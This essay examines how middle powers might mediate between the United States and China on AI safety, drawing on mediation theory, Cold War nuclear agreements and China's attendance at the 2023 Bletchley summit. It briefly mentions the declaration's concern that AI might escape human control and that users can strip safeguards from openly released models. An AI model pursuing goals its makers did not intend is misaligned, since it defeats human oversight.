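# Mediation and US-China rivalry in AI safety diplomacy

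## The two AI powers and what a mediator does

AI safety diplomacy consists of talks between governments on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It took shape in November 2023, when Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It has since spread to further summits, the United Nations and, in 2026, direct talks between the United States and China. Those two countries lead the field and compete to dominate it, but middle powers have done much of the diplomatic work. These are states such as Britain, South Korea, Singapore and India, which have diplomatic influence but do not lead in AI. Scholars of international mediation have debated for decades what such states can do between two rivals, mostly with wars and border disputes in mind.

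### Why the talks turn on two countries

Nearly all frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, come from American and Chinese companies. Training them takes enormous computing power, and the United States has far more of it than China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include two from each of the two leading countries. The report counts supercomputers by location, and China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of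 the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

The gap in models is much smaller. The United Nations panel reported 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everyone else. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, with South Korea third at 5. It also found that the best American model led the best Chinese one in performance by only 2.7% in March 2026. By the panel's count, the two countries produced 94 of 107 notable models, so a safety agreement would miss a large share of them if either country stayed out, and an agreement among only the other countries would cover very few.

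### Export controls

Part of the gap in computing power results from deliberate American policy. The United States uses export controls, which require companies to apply for a license, which the government can refuse, before selling certain technology abroad. These controls work unusually well on AI chips because the supply chain depends on so few firms. The United Nations panel names three that each hold at least 80% of a world market: NVIDIA in the United States, which designs AI chips; TSMC in East Asia, which manufactures the most advanced ones; and ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

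The US Commerce Department issued the first controls aimed broadly at China's AI computing on October 7, 2022. Exporters needed a license to sell China any chip above set thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which chips pass data to one another. NVIDIA's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models, exceeded these thresholds. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make them, and applied to chips made in other countries with American technology. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which was legal to sell to China until the department tightened the thresholds a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the H800 among several products designed around the controls.

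China's government condemned the rules as an abuse of trade policy, and the grievance has strained the safety talks ever since. Whether the controls could become part of a bargain depends on what Washington wants from them, and Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, found American policymakers divided on that. Some expected a military contest, in which case chips resemble arms and Washington would not trade them for any promise about safety. Others wanted market share, which makes every refused sale a loss. A third position is to grant access to chips as a favor, on conditions, and only this position gives a negotiator much to work with.

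### What a mediator does

Zartman and Touval's *International Mediation* (1985) defines mediation as a third party's intervention in a conflict with the stated purpose of helping to reduce or resolve it through negotiation. Both adversaries have to accept the intervention. The mediator does not use force and, unlike an arbitrator, issues no binding verdict. The paper identifies three mediator roles in eight case studies, most of them from the 1960s to the early 1980s.

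Zartman and Touval describe three roles for a mediator. A communicator carries messages between parties who cannot or will not speak to each other, as Algeria did between the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981 over the American hostages in Tehran. A formulator drafts terms. In the talks that ended white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the British foreign secretary Lord Carrington built a settlement from one side's demand for a constitution with guarantees and the other's demand for free elections. A manipulator, the most forceful of the three, changes the parties' incentives. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin did this at Tashkent in 1966, when he pressed India and Pakistan toward a troop withdrawal by threatening to call off the mediation. In practice mediators mix these roles, and because the case studies lean toward successes, we cannot tell from them how often each method fails.

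According to Zartman and Touval, some mediators want to end a conflict that harms them, and others want influence with one or both parties. Middle-sized states also mediate because they have few other ways to raise their standing, and because it lets them avoid taking sides when a stronger ally presses them to. This describes the position of several governments between Washington and Beijing fairly well.

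### Must a mediator be neutral?

Most people assume that a mediator must be neutral, and so do many practitioners. According to *What's so Bad about Bias?*, the United Nations' 2012 guidance for mediators lists impartiality among eight fundamentals of effective mediation. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state who tried to prevent war between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, wrote that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral."

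Zartman and Touval disagreed, arguing from their cases that a party judges a mediator by whether it can produce an acceptable outcome, and that the mediator's closeness to the other side may help. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation even though Moscow was close to India, because Moscow might be able to persuade India to agree. The United States accepted Algeria because Algerian diplomats could reach people near Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader.

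*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) made a more surprising claim, about when a mediator should be believed. Mediators often have to tell one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. Kydd, a political scientist, modeled this as a small game in which two players divide a prize. Player 1 holds more of the prize than it would probably keep after a war, so it prefers peace on present terms. Player 2 may or may not be willing to fight for a bigger share, and player 1 does not know which. A generous offer gives up part of the prize, while a stingy one risks war. The mediator has private information about player 2 that is right more often than wrong, and can report it before player 1 makes the offer.

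If player 1 believes the mediator's report, it will make a larger offer on hearing that player 2 is resolved to fight than on hearing that player 2 is bluffing. A larger offer makes war less likely, so a mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to report resolve whatever its private information shows. Player 1 knows this and learns nothing from the warning. A mediator who shares some of player 1's stake in the prize also dislikes needless concessions, and will report a bluff if it learns that player 2 is probably bluffing. Player 1 can therefore believe this mediator when it reports that player 2 is resolved.

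Kydd's numerical example shows how strong a mediator's temptation to lie is. Player 1 holds 60% of the prize and would have a 40% chance of winning a war, player 2 is equally likely to fight or accept the present division, and the mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time. When that information suggests player 2 is bluffing, the chance of war is 20% if the mediator reports this honestly and about 3% if it falsely warns that player 2 would fight. If war harms the mediator as much as it harms player 1, the mediator will be honest only if it cares about player 1's share at least 78% as much as player 1 does, so a slight bias toward player 1 is not enough. If it cares more than about 138% as much, it would hide a real danger of war to spare player 1 a concession.

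Kydd read two cases this way. Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri had good reason to think Washington favored London, and he dismissed it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin brought the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic a similar warning about a NATO invasion. Milosevic saw Russia as a friend and gave in. The second case is less certain than the first, because Kydd notes a rival account by Andrew Stigler in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

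Later research has mostly contradicted him on the general question. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, agreed that mediators succeed by supplying information, but found in a formal model and in data on conflicts that impartial mediators generally do better. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, also judged biased mediation relatively ineffective. Beber added that the third parties most likely to settle a dispute are unlikely to mediate it, so a simple count of successes is hard to interpret.

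Kydd's argument is weakest in assuming that the mediator speaks only once and faces no penalty for lying. Governments deal with each other for decades, and a mediator caught raising a false alarm loses its usefulness. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, accepts that bias can make a mediator credible but adds other sources of credibility, including the press in democracies, which is more likely to expose a deception. Kydd's later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, reaches a different result for cases where two parties would both gain from cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat. In these cases, a mediator biased toward one side is ineffective, and so is one who wants only cooperation. A credible mediator cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and is not too averse to conflict. A reputation for honesty can make up for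 a limited amount of bias or indifference.

AI safety looks more like this second task, because Washington and Beijing each want to know whether the other would keep a promise, for instance to hold back a dangerous model. Neither really needs a third party to say that the other is determined to compete. The later article's account of a mediator best fits a state that fears AI accidents itself, takes a middle position on the rivalry and expects to deal with both capitals many times in the future. The 2003 argument still applies to the narrower job of vouching for a warning. Washington has more reason to believe an American ally that calls a Chinese warning serious than a government that says the same but merely wants calm.

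### Hosts, rival forums and unofficial talks

Journalists often call it mediation when a government has only hosted the talks. A convener gets rivals to the same meeting, whether or not it then helps them agree. The United Nations acted as a convener in July 2026, when it gathered all 193 member states in Geneva for a dialogue on governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Convening requires an invitation that both rivals will accept, and it can succeed completely even if the talks produce nothing.

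Unlike a mediator, the founder of a rival forum sets up separate talks, chooses the participants and drafts rules without the other power. The forum may do useful work among its members, and its founder may sincerely describe it as open to all, but it still gives third countries a side to join in the rivalry. Organizers rarely say which kind of meeting they are holding, so it helps to check whether both powers are present and able to change the text.

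Talks also differ in who takes part. In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, people speak for their governments, and what they say can bind or embarrass those governments. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists or former officials, who then pass the results to people in power. Participants can try out concessions that no minister could be seen to offer, but nothing they agree has any force until a government adopts it. The Oslo talks of 1993 began as Track 2 and became Track 1. Two Israeli academics began meeting Palestinian officials quietly in Norway, Israel's government sent its own diplomats once the drafts looked promising, and the talks led to a signed accord.

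### What a third party can offer

A mediator between the United States and China has less leverage than Kosygin and Carrington had. In Zartman and Touval's account, leverage comes from the parties' need for a way out, from the mediator's ability to shift its support toward one side, and from side payments, which are benefits the mediator can give or withhold. Henry Kissinger, as US secretary of state, could offer economic aid to Rhodesia's white settlers. No government can offer either AI power a comparable inducement. Leicht points out that middle powers control neither the computing power nor the advanced models that everyone wants, and depend on the great powers for access to them.

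Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, objects that this picture of the supply chain is too simple. Withholding ASML's machines alone could cut any country off from advanced chips, and Liu argues that states with such niches could pool them to gain bargaining power. Liu is right that these states hold essential goods, but they are not free to use them as they like. China lacks the most advanced chips and the machines to make them, and Dutch and Taiwanese firms could in principle supply both. But the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld a license for sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and the 2022 rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. The offer Beijing would value most therefore needs Washington's consent. The United States already buys from both firms.

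Middle powers have some leverage because both rivals want their markets and their support for international rules, but a state that uses that leverage to favor one side soon stops looking like a mediator to the other. The remaining source of leverage is the parties' own need for a solution, which Zartman and Touval found to be the main source in their cases. Iran and the United States needed Algeria because they would not meet directly. Washington and Beijing can talk whenever they choose, so a third party has to offer something they cannot easily produce themselves, such as a technical finding that both trust or a draft that neither wants to be seen proposing.

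## How Cold War rivals cooperated on nuclear safety, and who helped (1955 to 1991)

While the United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other and armed opposite sides in wars on several continents, they also signed agreements meant to make a catastrophe less likely. Both sides of today's debate on AI cite that record. The most important agreements were the 1963 hotline agreement and Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Other governments and groups of scientists contributed to most of them, mainly by supplying drafts and technical knowledge.

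### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. On June 20, 1963, their negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva that set up a direct line. According to *Hotline Agreements*, by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, the line carried only text, between teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin. The two governments feared that leaders on a telephone would rely too much on rapid translation, and a written message gave its reader time to think.

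*Hot Line Agreements*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces the idea of a hotline to disarmament plans that the United States and the Soviet Union published in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. Both had asked for fast communication between heads of government, but the Soviet Union would not separate this from its program for general disarmament. In December 1962 the United States proposed that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, and the two countries agreed on the hotline six months later.

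Neither side needed inspectors, because operators tested the hotline every day and both sides would have noticed if it failed. Third parties did little beyond providing a route for the cable, which ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the two governments used the line almost two dozen times, and Washington explained movements of its Mediterranean fleet that Moscow might have taken for an attack. The governments have never published a full list of its uses, so we cannot say how often it mattered. They modernized it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, and it has lasted longer than most of the arms treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended in February 2026, according to The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that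 hotlines between the two countries still worked, according to Mail.ru's *Рябков подтвердил, что горячие линии между РФ и США продолжают работать*.

### The eight non-aligned states and the test ban

A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on, because a country that cheated could improve its weapons while its rival kept to the ban. Tests in the air spread radioactive fallout across borders, which alarmed the public and made the tests easy to detect. The main sign of an underground test is a tremor like that of a small earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as espionage. Talks began in 1958 and had reached deadlock by 1961, when Moscow ended a three-year pause in testing.

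In March 1962 the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee began work in Geneva. It had five members from each alliance, although France refused to take its seat, and eight that belonged to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). On April 16 the eight submitted a joint memorandum on monitoring a nuclear test ban. They suggested using existing seismic stations, with new ones where necessary, and sending the readings to an international commission of scientists. If the commission could not explain a tremor, the country where it occurred could invite the scientists to visit the site.

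The eight nations' memorandum did not make clear whether a country had to issue that invitation. The Soviet delegation treated it as voluntary, and the American delegation called this a misreading. The Americans worried, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, that Moscow might produce a treaty draft supposedly based on the memorandum, which would put them in a difficult position. They advised relating any new American move to the eight nations' proposals, at least superficially. Soviet diplomats faced the same pressure. According to the United Nations transcripts, they welcomed the idea of national stations in place of an international network, and a Western delegate then asked when they had ever shown any willingness to negotiate on it. Britain's delegate said the memorandum should be the bridge between the two sides.

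The eight were what Zartman and Touval call formulators, mediators who draft terms, though they claimed to offer new thoughts rather than a blueprint. That autumn, a delegate at the United Nations General Assembly said the memorandum had not worked quite as its sponsors intended but had "certainly unfrozen the situation." This was generous, since the quarrel over inspection went on. The assembly's resolution of November 1962 came closer to what the rivals eventually signed. It recommended that, if they could not agree on a full ban by January 1963, they should immediately stop tests in the air, in space and under water, and suspend underground tests for the time being. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the vote, the Soviet bloc opposed this paragraph. Washington and London opposed a different one, which asked for all tests to end by January 1. The two governments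 had proposed a treaty covering the three environments that August, so the non-aligned states did not invent the final formula, although they gave it the support of most of the world.

Scientists also tried to resolve the dispute over inspections. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued a manifesto that called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war, and the first such conference was held in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that could operate on a country's territory without foreign staff. In December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted more inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test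 Ban Treaty Turns 50*, and the talks stalled again.

### Britain in the Moscow talks

Britain had its own nuclear weapons and was America's closest ally, so it was not neutral. Its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted a test ban more urgently than Kennedy did, and many commentators credit him with keeping the negotiations alive. In April 1963 he and Kennedy jointly proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted. Macmillan told the House of Commons in June that the three leaders' letters had led to the agreement to meet (Hansard, 1963).

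On July 15 Khrushchev told the envoys, the American diplomat Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham, that he would allow no inspections. Another *Editorial Note* from the U.S. State Department quotes Harriman's report, which says that the envoys saw no use in arguing. They replied that their governments preferred a complete ban but would accept one covering the air, space and water, without inspection. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. The three delegations initialled the text on July 25.

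Hailsham had little influence on the test ban's terms. Before the talks, he told the Americans that his instructions were to agree to whatever Washington and Moscow agreed on a ban of this kind, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Britain was useful earlier, when Macmillan acted as a communicator and did much of his persuading in Washington. This supports Zartman and Touval's view that a mediator's closeness to one side can help.

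The treaty sets up no system for checking compliance, so each country watches the others with its own instruments, such as aircraft that collect radioactive debris and satellites that detect flashes. The treaty is still in force, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union or Russia has since tested a weapon in the air. China denounced the treaty as a fraud and exploded its first bomb the next year, and France also stayed out. The treaty ended most fallout, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and the arms race continued. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) gives totals of 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests, most of them after 1963.

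### Sweden and the detection of explosions

Sweden specialized in detecting underground tests. Its defense research institute opened a sensitive seismic station at Hagfors in 1969, and in 1976 the Swedish government persuaded the Geneva disarmament conference to set up a Group of Scientific Experts on detection. Seismologists from both blocs joined it. Under Swedish chairmen, they designed a worldwide system for exchanging readings and tested it in 1984 and 1991. They could do this while their governments remained far apart on a ban, because what a seismometer can detect does not depend on politics. Sweden was again a formulator, this time with evidence that both sides could check.

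The experts' work fed into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Robert Floyd, head of the organization that oversees the treaty, says its network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world. Good detection makes the ban possible to check, but the treaty also depends on governments' willingness to ratify it. It is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and nine are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026). The big powers have kept a voluntary pause in testing since the 1990s, and in January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a test since 1945. But Washington and Moscow had both threatened to resume testing a few months earlier, and Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не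 испытанный временем* (2026) described the pause as in doubt.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s Washington and Moscow both feared that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons. China had tested one in 1964, and Moscow worried especially about West Germany. In August 1967 the two governments submitted matching drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming it. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968. Seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed American ratification, and the treaty came into force only in March 1970.

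Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that had tested one before 1967 promise not to help them do so. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material that the countries without weapons declare. The two superpowers had agreed on inspections that applied almost entirely to other countries, which was much easier than accepting inspections on their own territory.

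Ireland had proposed the basic bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the United Nations, which adopted it as a resolution in 1961. The eight non-aligned states in Geneva then got the nuclear powers to promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and secured a review of the treaty every five years. They acted as formulators, but they also bargained for themselves, since the treaty would bind them. Its members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and it now has about 190 members, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

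One part of the bargain was never written down, which made it easy for a later government to disown. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied European countries and trained allied forces to use them. A chapter in the Russian PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025) examines whether Moscow tacitly accepted this in the 1960s and why it began to object in the 2010s.

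### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain acted as formulator of the fourth agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1968 it proposed separating biological weapons from the stalled talks on chemical ones, and the next year it offered a draft. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, and the Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but allows research for protection and other peaceful purposes.

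The Biological Weapons Convention, which is still in force, has never had inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this arrangement partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. In the years just after signing, the Soviet government expanded its program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and in 1992 the Russian president Boris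 Yeltsin admitted it.

The superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention during détente, the friendliest period of the Cold War, and a month later they agreed to limit missile defenses and long-range missiles. They agreed to the hotline and the test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and both held. Four cases are too few to settle much, but in these, how easily a breach could be detected predicted the outcome better than the state of relations did.

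### Pugwash and IIASA

The Pugwash conferences continued through all this as unofficial talks. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that they sometimes served as an informal backchannel between the governments. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would not work against a determined opponent. The Soviet government defended such systems for several more years, then agreed to limit them in 1972. As communicators, the scientists probably helped the argument reach Moscow, but the cost of the systems and the prospect of an American one were reason enough for the Soviet government to change its mind.

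Scientific bodies from twelve Eastern and Western countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in 1972, and it opened at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its researchers studied shared problems such as energy and pollution, and avoided weapons. On nuclear safety, IIASA was a convener and filled none of the mediator roles. On acid rain, it became a formulator, because European governments used a model built there to negotiate limits on sulfur emissions. Despite IIASA's harmless subjects, the Reagan administration ended American government funding in 1982, and a private academy in Massachusetts kept up the American membership.

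### Did the United States help the Soviet Union lock its weapons?

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. Kennedy ordered such locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (June 6, 1962). According to documents at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the locks were meant to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or a disturbed soldier trying to fire one.

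According to an often-repeated story, American officials then let the Soviets learn about the locks so that they would install their own. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this as a precedent for helping a competitor stay safe. The usual evidence is conversations among scientists and a public speech in December 1962 in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that Washington made the idea known, but it does not show that Americans handed over designs.

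It is much less certain that the disclosure changed anything in Moscow. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that early Soviet weapons had no such devices, which came "much later." The Soviet government relied at first on physical separation. From 1958 a special directorate of the defense ministry stored most warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. During the Cuban crisis the defense minister twice cabled the Soviet commander on the island to forbid any nuclear use without Moscow's explicit permission, according to *Warsaw Pact*, a study of Soviet nuclear operations. Podvig reports from an interview that when engineers later designed a new command system, they aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

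Blair (1992), in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R*, drew partly on interviews with former Soviet missile officers and judged the Soviet safeguards stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. He attributed them to a political culture of collective decisions and central control. A government with that outlook had its own reasons to want locks on its weapons. Podvig warns that the Soviet record on nuclear accidents comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Evidence of American influence may therefore still turn up, but these accounts make sense without it. RAND suggests that technical help could also advance China's AI, and that incident reporting and methods of managing risk may be safer subjects for cooperation.

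### What the lasting agreements had in common

Few governments had to agree. Two negotiated the hotline, three negotiated the test ban, and two wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before asking others to join. They also all feared nuclear harm, and *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defense research organization CNA, finds the basis for cooperating with Russia and China in a shared interest in avoiding it. Each government could also check the others by means it was willing to accept, such as a daily test message, aircraft that collected radioactive dust, or inspectors in other countries' reactors. The Biological Weapons Convention was also written by few governments and addressed a common danger, but it lacked a means of checking compliance.

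As with nuclear weapons, few countries lead in AI, although private companies build most of the models. Washington and Beijing share some fears about AI, but they have not yet faced the same danger at the same moment, as the Cold War rivals did in the Cuban missile crisis. Limits on AI are also mostly harder to verify from outside a country. A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters debris that a rival can collect beyond the tester's borders, while a data center looks much the same from a satellite whether the model inside is harmless or dangerous. Finding out would require access to computers and software that each country guards closely, and the Soviet Union refused much less intrusive visits in 1963. In this respect, a promise not to build a dangerous model is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the test ban. An incident channel, an agreed line for warning another government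 of a serious AI incident, is closer to the hotline, because both governments can test it every day.

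## How China came to Bletchley Park (2023)

China was not an obvious guest at the first AI safety summit. When British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, his government presented it as a follow-up to talks among the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose leaders had agreed in Hiroshima a month earlier to take a shared approach to AI. In September, the Financial Times reported that the organizers had at first described the guests as "like-minded countries." By then, two British ministers were publicly defending an invitation to China.

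### The invitation

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the newspaper he did not think "we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, reasoned that China would be active in AI whatever Britain did. The public had just learned that police had arrested a researcher in the British parliament on suspicion of spying for Beijing, and some members of Sunak's Conservative Party were attacking his policy of engagement. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that she urged him to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy."

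Sunak replied in a speech on October 26 that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Dowden had confirmed that morning that Beijing had accepted the invitation, but added that the government would wait and see, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat and deputy national security adviser, did much of the persuading. Sunak had made them his representatives for the summit in August, and they spent the following weeks winning over governments and companies. China had to decide that a British event was worth attending, and the United States had to tolerate China's presence. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, presumed in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists,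 doomers and securo-pragmatists* that Sunak had obtained American consent.

Britain reportedly invited President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023). China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Reuters reported that officials from the foreign ministry and representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent would accompany him.

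### What the rivals did in the same fortnight

On October 17, two weeks before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. It dropped the limit on the speed of links between chips, which NVIDIA had designed its H800 to meet. The new limits covered a chip's total processing power and its processing power relative to its size, which made it harder to get around the controls by joining several smaller chips. The H800 exceeded the new limits. Exporters also needed licenses to sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to about 40 more countries, from which dealers might resell chips to China.

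*Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of violating the principles of competition and a market economy. The day after the rules came out, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. In this statement of principles, China's government calls for people to keep control of AI, for developing countries to have a larger voice in governing it, and for talks at the United Nations on a new international body. It also opposes technological barriers and "unilateral coercive measures," which Chatham House took as a reference to the American controls.

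On October 30, Chatham House thought Beijing might still withdraw at the last minute because of the chip rules. The same day, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the American government when they trained AI models powerful enough to threaten national security, and to give it the results of safety tests. The G7 also published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that day. Sunak had hoped to make Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation," and LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* contrasted this with Biden's aim of ensuring "that America leads the way."

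Chinese scientists had also begun to speak publicly about the dangers. Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, had met Western colleagues at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire that month, and he co-wrote an October 26 paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that Chinese officials might have approved the paper in advance. If so, Drexel thought, Beijing might really be worried, or it might see some other advantage in safety talks, such as time for its own companies to catch up.

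### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain led the drafting of an agreed statement that the governments at the summit published on November 1. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The countries include the United States, China, Britain, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

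The governments define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and include some specialized systems that could cause similar harm. A fixed threshold would soon be out of date. They expect danger from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent," meaning that a model might pursue something its makers did not want. They are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional." They say these risks are hard to predict partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

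The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the danger. The governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each will write its own policies, which may differ with national circumstances. They also support an international network of research on frontier safety and agree to meet again in 2024. They affirm that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing powerful systems. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in about three pages. The declaration has no legal force, no system for checking compliance, and no dates other than the 2024 meeting.

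The Bletchley Declaration was easier for China and the United States to sign because it left out export controls, military AI and the open release of models. Hall and Ray, in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), suggest that its focus on distant and rather vague risks also helped, because governments find it easier to unite over those than over present disputes about disinformation, copyright or elections. This is plausible, and a reason not to read too much into the signatures. But the two governments had never before jointly acknowledged that people might lose control of advanced AI.

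### Raimondo and Wu

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke in the same opening session as Wu. Her department had issued the new chip rules fifteen days earlier. She argued that countries could compete vigorously but still had to look for "global solutions to global problems," as Hall and Ray report. Since then, the United States has usually taken the same position, that cooperation on safety can continue alongside competition but the chip controls are not up for discussion.

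Wu also called for cooperation and promised that China would contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported his pledge to work with Western governments on managing the risks. But he connected safety to access, telling the summit that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI," according to Coulter and Sandle. Drexel took this as an allusion to the chip controls. China Daily noted that Wu also presented Xi's initiative, and the Chinese delegation asked for developing countries to have more say, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

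Wu also asked countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms, which let anyone download a model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Drexel pointed out that China benefits from this practice because it gives Chinese companies access to Western work. Some people in the West had begun to worry about open release, because users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. But Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and the French company Mistral also released models openly, so the argument did not divide the summit neatly into East and West. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a debate in which some participants stressed the risks and others the gains for innovation and transparency, including in safety research.

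### Who met whom on the second day

Reports conflict on whether China took part on November 2. That day Reuters reported, in a story carried by Rappler, that China "was not present." eNCA, a South African broadcaster, reported that the organizers had not invited China to the more sensitive closed discussions. On November 3 China's science ministry announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on November 2, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Hall and Ray also place Wu in the closed meetings of "government leaders."

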